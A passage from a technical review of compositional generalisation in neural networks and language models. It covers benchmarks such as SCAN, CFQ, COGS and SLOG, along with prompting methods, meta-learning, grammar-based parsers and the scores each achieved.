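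A small example shows the effect of α. Suppose there are only two compounds, and each makes up half of the test set. If one of them never occurs in training, D is 0.46 with α = 0.1. If that compound makes up 1% of the training set, D falls to 0.13. With α = 0.5, the same change only reduces D from 0.29 to 0.23.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 questions with matching queries for Freebase, a large database of facts. Grammar rules generated the questions, so the atoms are rules and the compounds are combinations of rules. A program then divided the data so that atom divergence was at most 0.02 and compound divergence was about 0.7.

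Three kinds of network, including transformers, trained on about 96,000 questions. On a random split, they scored between 97.4% and 98.5%. On splits with high compound divergence, where the test questions combine familiar parts in new ways, they scored between 14.9% and 18.9%. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while length accounted for only 11% to 22%. New combinations therefore caused these networks much more trouble than longer questions did.

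The most common error was to leave out a condition. For a question about a "female Spanish film producer", the best network wrote a query that didn't mention "female". Someone who read the query could see that a condition was missing, even if the answer happened to be correct.

CFQ's method depends on knowing which rules produced each question, but questions that people write have no record of this. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) instead finds the atoms and compounds in the queries. In a geography query, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound.

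### COGS and its logical forms

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a wider range of English sentences and asked networks to translate them into logical forms. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

```
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)
```

The numbers are word positions, counting from 0, and the asterisk marks a noun with "the". The formula describes an event, x2, in which the hedgehog eats the cake. A reader can therefore check each part of the formula against a word in the sentence.

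The test has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences for each. Eighteen of them require lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training set, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three require structural generalisation, in which the sentence structure itself is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but modify subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training.

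The networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds. Average accuracy on the new combinations was 35% for transformers, and 32% and 16% for two kinds of recurrent network. These scores varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the structural tests was at or near zero. Giving the networks 100 examples of each key word instead of one raised their scores on the lexical tests but didn't help with new structures. SLOG, a later benchmark, therefore concentrates on structure.

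A network can score low on COGS without misinterpreting the sentences. Kim and Linzen counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected formula exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect performance.

All these early scores are outdated, because they come from small networks that researchers trained from scratch between 2017 and 2020, using only the benchmark's own examples. Current language models are far larger and have learned from vast amounts of text before anyone tests them.

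### Breaking a command into smaller commands

Prompting produced the biggest jump in scores. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a language model two prompts without training it further. The first contained 8 examples of how to split a SCAN command into simpler ones, and the second 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions.

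One of their splitting examples is "look around right thrice and walk", which becomes four smaller commands. The model would translate these in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt:

| Smaller command | Translation | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| look right | RTURN LOOK | 2 |
| look around right | the previous sequence, four times | 8 |
| look around right thrice | the previous sequence, three times | 24 |
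| walk | WALK | 1 |

The last two sequences together give the 25-action answer. The model wrote repetitions in a short form, such as "LOOK" * 2, and an ordinary program expanded them.

With this method, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% on SCAN's length test, compared with 16.7% when the prompt contained only commands and their translations. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps but doesn't first split the command, scored 16.2%, so the improvement came from splitting the command.

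The written steps also make mistakes easier to find. In one of the 13 failures, the model correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions of a turn and a run. It then had to triple this, but wrote 9 repetitions instead of 12. In 7 others, it translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order because it treated "after" as "and".

### Extending the method to CFQ and COGS

SCAN is simple enough that a few examples can cover the whole language, and the translation of a phrase never depends on the words around it. Neither is true of CFQ. For example, "art director" translates into a relation between a person and a film in a question about the film's "art director and editor", but into a statement about the person's occupation in a question about "an art director that M1 and M2 employed".

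Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, changed the method to deal with these problems. It has three steps:

1. A series of prompts asks the model to find the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in the sentence, which produces a tree.
2. A program compares this tree with the trees of stored training examples and picks examples that cover as many of its parts as possible. For CFQ, it chooses between 4 and 35 examples from a pool of 1,000.
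3. The model translates a series of complete sentences that become more and more complex, ending with the original. It might start with "What was directed by M3", for example. Using complete sentences gives each phrase some context.

This approach scored 95.0% on the CFQ splits with high compound divergence, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system. On a sample of 500 questions, it scored 94.4%, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 87.2% and prompting with plain examples scored 80.8%. On COGS, it scored 99.2%.

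Prompting accounts for only part of the improvement on COGS. Drozdov and colleagues used simpler formulas without numbered variables. They also list a score of 89.8% for T5-base, a small language model that other researchers trained on COGS in the usual way. Much of the rise from 35% therefore came from earlier training on ordinary text, from the simpler formulas, or from both.

### What a prompted model may already know

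These scores measure something different from what the original experiments measured. When a small network failed on "jump twice", Lake and Baroni knew that its training data had never combined "jump" with another word. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet includes "jump" in many sentences, so leaving "jump twice" out of the prompt doesn't make the combination new to the model.

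The model may also have seen the benchmark itself, since SCAN, CFQ and COGS were all public before 2022. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge this but think memorised answers can't explain their results, because plain examples worked less well than their method. They also point out that the model had to translate intermediate sentences it could not have seen. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the model recited answers, but a model could also have learned the rules of the task from published examples or code and applied them to new sentences.

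The prompts supply some of the missing evidence. Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. Their example "look around right thrice and walk" translates to 25 actions, so it would belong in the length test under the original design. It also has the "around … thrice" form that the length training set lacks. The prompt shows how to split this command but does not give its translation.

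A high score from a prompted model is still useful to someone who wants to use the model, because it shows that the model can apply the rules reliably when given suitable steps and examples. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out those rules from a limited training set, which is what the original design tests.

### Practising on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to small networks but trained them by meta-learning. In this method, a network learns how to learn by practising on a long series of short tasks called episodes. Each episode has its own invented language, a few study examples and some new instructions to carry out.

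In one episode, "dax" might mean a red circle and "zup" a yellow one. If the study examples show that "blicket" puts the first item on both sides of the second, then "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red. In the next episode, "dax" might mean something else, so memorising word meanings doesn't help, and the network has to work out the rules from that episode's study examples. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 different grammars, and it could then follow new instructions in languages it had never seen.

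They compared the network with people on the same kind of task. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) reports that 23 people studied 14 instructions and then tried 10 new ones, some of which combined more rules than any of the study examples. On average, 80.7% of their answers followed the rules. Many of the errors had a pattern. For instance, people often gave exactly one circle for each word, even when a word was supposed to rearrange or repeat the others.

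Lake and Baroni see the 2023 result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity. But that argument was about what a network's architecture can explain, and here the training, which used only compositional languages, largely explains the result. Critics can also object to calling the network's errors "human-like", because Lake and Baroni designed the training procedure by hand to reproduce the patterns in people's mistakes.

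The 2026 work removes this last objection. Lake and colleagues trained a larger network first on languages with strict rules, and then on answers from 166 people working with eight other sets of rules. The network learned the human error patterns from the data, and it predicted the answers of the original 23 people slightly better than the 2023 network had.

### From words to shapes

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, tested whether meta-learning also works outside language, using coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid. In each episode, an object's shape, colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each indicate a different change. In one, for example, a certain shape means "rotate clockwise", a certain colour means "move right", and the neighbour means "extend to the left".

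The network saw six examples of single changes and six examples of two changes together. It then had to apply all three changes to a new object. Mondorf and colleagues made sure the sets of three changes in the test never appeared as answers in the training episodes.

| Model | Three changes, after examples of one and two | Three changes, after examples of the same three |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning network, 5.7 million parameters | 78.3% | 99.9% |
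| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.5% | 64.0% |

Parameters are a model's adjustable values, of which general-purpose language models have billions. The right-hand column shows that the general-purpose models had trouble with the grids even when they didn't have to combine anything new. But o3-mini got almost two-thirds of those cases right and almost none of the cases that required a new combination, so combining the changes was a serious problem for it. In more than 30% of its errors, it made only one of the three changes.

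The comparison favours the small network, which was trained on 82,908 episodes of exactly this kind. Another system, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.7%, but reached 78.2% after extra training on the study examples from the test. The results are also weak evidence about current general-purpose models, which are much more capable than o3-mini and GPT-4o.

The network depended heavily on the examples of two changes. Across four splits of the data, it averaged 86.7%. This fell to 75.3% without the examples of single changes, and to 21.0% without the examples of two changes. The network could generalize from two changes to three, but usually not directly from one to three.

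### Rewarding the whole answer

Most systems trained on these benchmarks learned by imitation, which means predicting each piece of the correct output in turn. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tried rewarding complete answers instead. They first trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by imitation. Each model then wrote eight answers to every training input, and a program gave a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest.

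Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for its group. If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Fu and Liu also tried a version that gave partial credit for using the right parts or the right overall pattern.

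The table compares their results with earlier scores. GeoQuery is a set of questions about US geography. Each 2026 figure is the best score that either model achieved.

| Test | Best original network | Least-to-most prompting, 2022 | Imitation, 2026 | Reinforcement learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 20.8% | 99.7% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| COGS | 35% | 99.2% | 82.1% | 83.9% |
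| CFQ, high compound divergence | 18.9% | 95.0% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | – | – | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | – | – | 43.2% | 46.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but usually by only a few points. On SCAN's "turn left" test, the best result was 79.1%, lower than the 90.3% that a small recurrent network had reached in 2017.

Most of the gain came from choosing better among answers that the models could already produce. On SCAN's length test, Llama's first answer was correct 11.0% of the time after imitation alone and 23.9% of the time after reinforcement learning with partial credit. When Fu and Liu counted a success if any of ten answers was correct, the scores were 23.8% and 24.4%. With either kind of training, none of the ten answers was correct for about three-quarters of the test commands.

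Llama and Qwen had also learned from large amounts of public text, which may have included SCAN. They had thousands of training examples, whereas code-davinci-002 had only the examples in its prompts. Possible exposure to the benchmark therefore can't fully explain code-davinci-002's 99.7% score. It had the advantage of a procedure that split each long command into short ones, while Llama and Qwen had to produce the whole sequence at once.

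## Why models fail on new sentence structures

Better training soon helped networks handle the new uses of words in COGS, but not the new structures. According to scores collected in *ReCOGS*, one transformer had reached 95% by 2021 on the lexical tests, such as the one that uses "hedgehog" as an object for the first time. It still scored zero on every structural test, including the one that uses phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects for the first time.

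The expected formulas show why the hedgehog is easier:

```
The baby liked the hedgehog.
*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2,x1) AND like.theme(x2,x4)

The pizza in the oven burned.
*pizza(x1); *oven(x4); pizza.nmod.in(x1,x4) AND burn.theme(x5,x1)
```

A network can interpret the hedgehog sentence by taking the formula for "The baby liked the cake" and swapping one word. It has no training formula to adapt for the pizza sentence, because the modifier (`nmod`) has to come before the verb and attach to a noun at the start of the sentence.

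English commands usually leave out the subject, but conditions include one. Given "If the report in the archive is out of date, stop", a system that can't handle modified subjects might check whether the archive, rather than the report, is out of date.

### SLOG's 17 tests

COGS has only three structural tests, so *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 17 tests of 1,000 sentences each. Several of these tests involve a gap, the place where a phrase would appear in an ordinary statement. In "What did Emma see?", the gap comes after "see".

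| What is new | Tests | Training and test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nesting | 6 | Chains of phrases ("in the bottle on the table"), chains of clauses ("said that Ava knew that …") and clauses in the middle of others ("the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased"). Training has up to two levels and exactly four. The tests have three, or 5 to 12. |
| Role of a modified noun | 4 | Training sentences have "the cake on the plate" and "the cat that froze" as direct objects. The tests have such phrases as subjects or indirect objects. |
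| Position of the gap | 2 | Training has gaps for subjects and direct objects. The tests have gaps for indirect objects, as in "Who did Noah give the cake to?" |
| Kind of question | 5 | Training has simple questions such as "Who saw the cat?" The tests include "Who was helped by Emma?" and "What did Emma say that the cat found?" |

A small transformer trained only on SLOG scored 27.1%. T5 and LLaMA, language models pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 40.6% and 40.1%. AM-Parser scored 70.8%. Its network predicts a piece of meaning for each word and a tree that shows which pieces belong together, and fixed algebraic rules then combine the pieces.

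The transformers often linked a verb to the nearest noun. In "A cat on the mat froze", they tended to interpret the mat as the thing that froze. T5 got 97.5% of sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat" right, but only 9.7% of those like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where "the mat" comes between "gave" and "a fish". When the modified noun was the subject, as in the first example, T5 got 0.8% right.

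These benchmarks can't show how a system would interpret the folder command, because their formulas have no symbol for "every" and always give phrases with "a" the widest possible scope.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Many researchers have blamed these failures on the transformer itself. Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller stated the view in the title of a 2022 paper, *Structural Generalization Is Hard for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. But low scores alone can't establish that an architecture is incapable of something. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) also takes the view that the task is hard for purely neural networks, but points out that proving this requires a formal definition rather than more experiments.

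The depth tests show a weakness that long outputs don't fully explain. No transformer that Li and colleagues tested got any deeply nested sentence right if the sentence's formula was longer than any in training. But even when the formula was no longer than those in training, T5 got only 37.0% right for chains of phrases, 17.7% for chains of clauses and none for clauses in the middle of others. The small transformer scored zero on sentences with three levels of clauses in the middle of others, although it had trained on two levels and on four.

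However, the same architecture does better after different training. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) gave T5 extra training in rearranging sentence structures before training it on SLOG. Two versions of this extra training raised its accuracy on clauses nested five or more levels deep in the middle of other clauses by 8 and 14 percentage points. Moisio and colleagues add that most of the evidence against transformers comes from COGS and its variants, so a peculiarity of that one task could explain it.

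### Is the test fair?

Perhaps the networks fail because their training data don't determine the right answer. Someone who sees phrases like "on the plate" only after objects could reasonably conclude that they belong only there. *ReCOGS* notes that many languages treat subjects and objects differently in other ways.

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model should receive enough data to support the generalisation a test requires. It defines fairness using a simple baseline learner that breaks each training example into functions and arguments and memorises every pair, like a lookup table. A training set is fair if it gives this learner a complete table of every function and its possible arguments.

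In COGS, one such function joins a subject to the rest of the sentence. "The hedgehog" has the same form of meaning as "the cat", so the table already covers it in a new role, and the hedgehog test is fair by this definition. The pizza test is unfair because "the pizza in the oven" has a different form, with two nouns and a relation between them, and the function never receives a subject of that form in training.

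Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) went further and argued that the pizza test is not even well posed. Moisio and colleagues describe three kinds of experiment behind this claim:

- A lexical test became harder when the test word no longer appeared in the same contexts as other words of its class.
- The structural test became easier when the training set included some sentences of the tested kind.
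- Language models that had seen modified subjects in ordinary text, but not the COGS test sentences, had no trouble with them.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that these structural tests are harder than the lexical ones. They agree that a training set that meets Geiger and colleagues' definition is fair, but argue that a set can be fair without meeting it, because the definition would rule out structural generalisation altogether. People can understand a sentence with a long subject even if they have never seen that kind of subject before, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a model.

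The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because adults have heard many modified subjects, while COGS networks have seen none. SLOG provides better evidence. It added 100 standalone phrases, such as "the cat on the table", to the training set to show that these phrases don't occur only as objects. The small transformer and T5 still scored close to zero on modified subjects. They seemed to have learned to attach modifiers such as "on the table" to the noun right after the verb, a rule that fits every full sentence in training.

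### How the formulas are written

*ReCOGS* attributes much of the failure to details of the formulas that don't affect their meaning. Each variable in COGS has a name like `x _ 3`, which the network has to write in three pieces. Removing the `x` and the underscore raised a transformer's accuracy on one lexical test from 62.4% to 81.1%.

This change barely improved results on the structural tests, where the numbers in the variables also matter. These numbers give word positions, so a deeply nested sentence needs numbers that never occur in training. The researchers joined existing training examples into longer ones, which added higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Networks trained with up to 3,072 of these longer examples did far better on deep nesting than any published system had.

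A similar problem affects modified subjects. Because modifiers follow objects in the training sentences, the networks learn to link modifiers to high numbers and to write them late in the formula. The researchers added sentences such as "The box in the tent Emma was um um lent", which moves the object to the front and inserts filler words. This raised the transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%.

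They also added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", as both subjects and objects. Accuracy rose to 24.7% when the formula gave these phrases their own label, and to 82.7% when it used the same label as for "in" and "on".

Moisio and colleagues doubted that word positions explained these last two gains. If they did, it should be enough to have the new phrases in subjects, where they supply the missing low numbers. So they removed them from objects and ran the experiment again:

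| Training data | New phrases have their own label | New phrases share the label of "in" and "on" |
|---|---|---|
| New phrases in subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| New phrases in subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

With separate labels, almost all of the gain disappeared, so word positions can't have been the main cause. With a shared label, the network could treat "painting" like "in", which it had already seen in subjects, so the test became lexical rather than structural.

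The way formulas are written still affects other results. Li and colleagues sorted each formula's conditions and renumbered its variables before scoring it. On questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?", this raised T5's score from 47.2% to 98.5%, so about half of its answers had the right meaning but differed from the reference in condition order or variable numbering. Inspecting the formulas by comparing them character by character would have led to all of those answers being rejected.

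*ReCOGS* introduces a revised benchmark of the same name, which gives variables random numbers. The transformer averaged only 4.5% on sentences whose subjects had modifiers, so better formulas did not solve the problem.

### Too few ways to build a phrase

Moisio and colleagues think the networks had too little evidence that all noun phrases work alike. They define the type diversity of a kind of phrase as the number of grammatical functions that build it. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one function, while "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" come from another. COGS has about 400 nouns but builds noun phrases in only three ways: as a name, as a simple noun, or as a noun with a phrase like "on a mat".

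To test the idea, they used Grammatical Framework to add other kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training data, but never put phrases with "in", "on" or "beside" in subjects. They trained 12 transformers on each version and measured accuracy on sentences whose subjects contain these phrases. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Training set | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
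|---|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with 60% more examples | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The larger training set in the first row didn't help, so the gains can't be due to the amount of data. Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and they made little difference, as Moisio and colleagues had predicted. The last step is less convincing because the invented phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", consist of two nouns joined by a linking word, so they resemble "the pizza in the oven" much more closely than adjectives or plurals do.

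These results count against both the claim that transformers can't do the task and the strict definition of fairness. The transformers eventually got most of the sentences right, although the lookup-table learner would fail on every version of the training set because none contains the tested combination. The results also support a milder form of the fairness argument, which is that a network that sees many kinds of phrase as both subjects and objects has better evidence that any noun phrase can fill either role.

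Moisio and colleagues then compared words and structures directly in 120 versions of SCAN. They varied the number of verbs, of patterns such as "opposite left", and of larger patterns that repeat or reorder three phrases. At each level, they held out one item and tested it in new combinations. Accuracy was around 0% to 3% when the tested level had little diversity and rose to between 60% and 90% when it had more. Accuracy was not clearly higher for words than for structures.

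Diversity elsewhere in the grammar had mixed effects. Adding 90 new phrase patterns raised accuracy on the held-out verb from 3% to 14% when there were 10 added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90. The drop was probably because the training set stayed the same size and so had fewer examples of each item. More diversity also increased compound divergence, which was associated with lower accuracy in the experiments by Keysers and colleagues.

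Combining extra type diversity with changes to the formulas raised average accuracy on 13 of SLOG's 17 tests from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 80% on clauses nested three levels deep in the middle of other clauses, and from nearly zero to about 35% on subjects with phrases like "on the table". But it reached 1.8% on subjects with relative clauses, such as "the cat that froze". A lack of type diversity therefore explains much of the failure on COGS but leaves a good deal of the failure on SLOG unexplained.

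The order of conditions in the formula also affected the networks' answers. For "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the formula should have a question mark in place of the recipient. Networks trained on the usual order wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2% of their answers to such questions, typically putting it in place of the jacket as well. The rate fell to 18.1% when the formula introduced the jacket before the act of returning it.

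### What explicit grammar adds

AM-Parser applies its rules in the same way at every depth, and it scored between 99.5% and 100% on all six depth tests. But it got every question like "What did Emma say that the cat found?" wrong. Li and colleagues traced this to the trees it builds, which don't allow the crossing links between words that these questions require.

Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, replaced AM-Parser's algebra with types from categorial grammar, which record on which side a word takes its arguments. The new parser works in three steps:

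1. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns the words into lists of numbers, and a small trained component uses these to choose one of 26 types for each content word.
2. A program combines neighbouring words with 37 fixed rules. In "The dog chased the cat beside a car", it joins "beside" to "car", attaches the result to "cat", gives "chased" its object and then adds the subject.
3. The program reads the roles off these steps. A noun phrase to the right of "chased" is the one being chased, and a noun phrase to the left is the chaser.

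"Beside a car" gets the same type whether it modifies a subject or an object. Wei argues that AM-Parser's network has to learn different labels for the two cases because the parser's algebra doesn't distinguish left from right.

The parser scored 75.9% on SLOG, compared with 70.8% for AM-Parser. It beat AM-Parser on all five tests that Wei classed as position shifts, by 29.9 points on average, but did worse on all six depth tests, by 31.9 points on average. Wei concludes that direction is the most likely cause of the gains.

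But a few tests dominate both averages. On relative clauses about an indirect object, AM-Parser scored 0% and the new parser scored 96.9%. Without that test, the average gain on position shifts is 13.1 points. Most of the loss on depth comes from chains of clauses such as "said that Ava knew that". The two parsers also differ in their training and in how they assign roles, and Wei could not switch off direction alone to measure its effect.

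*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a system that learns how to combine words. It also starts from BERT and uses similar types. It repeatedly updates each word's list of numbers in response to the word's two neighbours, for up to 60 steps, instead of applying fixed rules. The title is slightly overstated, because a parser with hand-written rules produced the system's training targets. The table compares the systems on some of the tests.

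| Test | AM-Parser | Directed types, BERT | Directed types, stronger encoder | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of clauses, 5–12 levels | 100% | 17.7% | 64.8% | 100% |
| Clauses in the middle of others, 5–12 levels | 99.5% | 80.6% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Subject with a phrase like "on the table" | 57.6% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Subject with a relative clause | 55.8% | 61.9% | 52.0% | 4.7% |
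| Relative clause about an indirect object | 0% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Question about something in an embedded clause | 0% | 48.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| All 17 tests | 70.8% | 75.9% | 90.7% | 67.3% |

The stronger encoder is DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer language model that replaced BERT in the parser with directed types. Using a larger model was not enough alone, since two other large encoders scored below 70%.

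Fixed rules help most clearly when the subject contains a phrase like "on the table". Once a parser with fixed rules has a rule for attaching such a phrase to a noun, it can use that rule on either side of the verb, whereas the learned system had to learn to do this and failed. On chains of clauses, however, the learned system was perfect and the parser did badly, because the parser also depends on a network to choose the right types.

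### What predictable failures are worth to an inspector

The learned system solved 11 of the 17 tests completely, though it solved two of those in only nine of ten training runs. Wei sorted the test sentences by grammatical structure and found that the system got either all or none of each kind right. For example, it scored 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns because it got all 414 questions like "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" right and all 586 active questions about an object or recipient wrong.

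Wei attributes all 5,539 failures to two missing operations. In 3,586 cases, the system failed to handle a verb whose object or recipient had moved to the front of a question. In the other 1,953, it failed to combine a modified subject with the verb that followed.

Wei's explanation for the missing operations is less certain. Wei says that SLOG's training set contains no questions or relative clauses, but Li and colleagues list both in it, including "What did Emma see?". So the system had seen objects move to the front of simple questions and still failed to extend the operation to other questions. Wei's explanation fits modified subjects better, because no full sentence in the training set has one.

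An inspector can use such a pattern without knowing its cause. If a command contains a modified subject, as in "If the report in the archive is out of date, stop", a program could hold the command for review or ask the user to rephrase it. In SLOG, the two kinds of failure account for about a third of the test sentences, and the system got almost all the others right. LLaMA, by contrast, got 28.9% of subjects with phrases like "on the table" right. Without a rule for telling which ones, someone would have to check them all.

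This kind of filter has to recognise the difficult structure reliably, so it needs a parser that doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it protects. Wei found the patterns by sorting answers to a known test, so a developer would also have to confirm them on new commands, including ones with words and structures that aren't in SLOG.

Errors are also easier to trace in the parser with directed types. Given the correct types, its fixed rules produced the right roles in 99.92% of the test sentences that Wei could check this way. When it misreads a command, an inspector can therefore look for a word with the wrong type instead of searching the whole system. But its failures are harder to predict than the learned system's. On chains of clauses with three levels, it averaged 18.8% with a standard deviation of 34.4 points across ten training runs, so a developer has to test each trained copy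 separately.

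## Tests of general-purpose language models

Researchers who train a network only on SCAN or COGS know exactly which combinations it has seen. A general-purpose language model is trained on much of the web, and testers usually can't find out which sentences were in its training data. They therefore need other ways to tell whether the model works out a command's meaning from its parts.

### Why held-out splits say little

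As with SCAN, a combination left out of the prompt may still have appeared in the model's training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* and note that it gets worse as training collections grow. Leakage weakens the evidence from good scores, but a failure is just as informative when the model was trained on similar sentences.

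Dhar and Søgaard (2024) add that researchers don't agree on which aspect of compositionality the older benchmarks measure. Their own tests, in *From Words to Worlds*, pair adjective–noun phrases with measurements inside models.

A tester can instead use invented words, for example by defining a "dax" as any file over 1 MB and then giving the instruction "Copy a dax to every folder". That sentence can't have been in the model's training data, although the pattern "Copy a … to every …" may have been.

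Testers also use controlled pairs of commands. If there are three reports, "Copy every report except Report 2" should have the same result as "Copy Reports 1 and 3", and a different result from "Copy every report". If everything except the wording stays the same, a consistent difference in the model's behaviour must come from the wording.

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with each other. If a model identifies Folder 2 as the oldest folder, "Copy Report 1 to the oldest folder" should put the report in the same place as "Copy Report 1 to Folder 2". This check works regardless of what was in the model's training data. But a model can be consistently wrong, so testers usually need to know the correct answer too.

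### What researchers accept as evidence

McCurdy and colleagues surveyed 79 researchers about the definition introduced earlier, under which a model behaves compositionally if getting the parts of an input right means that it also gets the whole right. In late 2022, 81% accepted this as a working definition. Several of them pointed out that although the definition leaves it to people to decide what the parts are, it doesn't specify who decides whether an output is correct. For example, two users who want different readings of the folder command will disagree about whether the same result is correct.

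Respondents were almost evenly split on whether current behavioural tests can establish that a model is capable of compositional behaviour, with 53% saying they can. Some of this group added that the researchers must control the training data. Researchers usually can't do this for general-purpose models. Among the sceptics, Marco Baroni and Andrew Lampinen called behavioural tests "necessary, but not sufficient". Others worried that success on an artificial task might not carry over to realistic ones.

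They also disagreed about how to improve models. Forty-three percent thought that changes to training data, tasks or prompts would be enough, while 40% thought that models need explicit symbols. More agreed that the models of the time fell short (88%) and that making them larger would not solve the problem (81%).

Those last two figures are weak evidence about current models, because most respondents answered around the time ChatGPT came out. McCurdy and colleagues invited updates in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4, but only 15 people replied, and 10 of them had not changed their views. The dispute about what behavioural tests can show is less dated, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

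### Five tests of compositional behaviour

Some of the disagreement arises because "compositional" covers several abilities. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues separate five of them and describe a test for each. They applied the tests to small networks that learned to edit strings of letters, but the same ideas work for commands about files:

| Test | What the tester checks | Example |
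|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Whether the system can combine parts it has only met separately | It has learned "Copy Report 1 to Folder 2" and "Delete every invoice", and receives "Copy every invoice to Folder 2". |
| Productivity | Whether it can handle longer inputs than those in training | It has learned commands with up to two steps, and receives one with six. |
| Substitutivity | Whether replacing a word with a synonym leaves the result unchanged | "Copy Report 1 to every folder" becomes "Copy Report 1 to every directory". |
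| Localism | Whether working out a part first gives the same result as processing the whole at once | For "Copy the newest report to Folder 2", the tester first asks for the newest report, then says "Copy Report 3 to Folder 2". |
| Overgeneralisation | Whether it applies a general rule to an exception during training | Copying normally leaves the original in place, but in the training examples "copy the contract" means moving it. A system that has learned the rule will at first leave the contract where it is. |

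The tests for substitutivity and localism compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on models whose training data is unknown. Systematicity and productivity tests require a known training set, and the overgeneralisation test requires observing the model as it learns. Once the model is trained, a tester can only state the exception to a rule in the prompt. If the model then applies the general rule, it has simply made a mistake, because the user asked for the exception.

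The localism test can mislead when a command has more than one scope reading. A system that carries out "copy a report" first has to choose a report before it gets to "every folder", which leaves only the same-report reading. If it copies a mixture of reports when given the whole command at once, it may have taken the any-report reading. The typed derivations avoided this problem because "copy a report" gave the next step a function rather than a chosen file.

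### Writing a formula and finding the person

Most benchmarks require either a formula or an answer. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tests models on both, using the Personal Relation Task. Each prompt lists who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child among six people, works through an example step by step, and ends with a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The correct answer is the formula `friend(parent(amber))` in one version of the task and the person, Felicia, in the other.

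In half of the prompts, arbitrary letters replaced the English words in the answers, so the formula became `x(k(h))` and Felicia became `q`. A model can write the English version of the formula by rearranging the question and adding brackets, without looking at the list of relations, but it has to look up each symbol to write the version with letters.

Five models answered 1,280 prompts each. They wrote the right formula 95.0% of the time and named the right person 79.8% of the time. The 32 human participants in the final sample did better at naming the person (82.8%) than at giving the formula (71.1%). The table breaks these results down by the number of relations in the phrase, though the participants saw only phrases with two.

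| Answer required | People, 2 relations | Models, 2 | Models, 3 | Models, 4 | Models, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in English | 89.1% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
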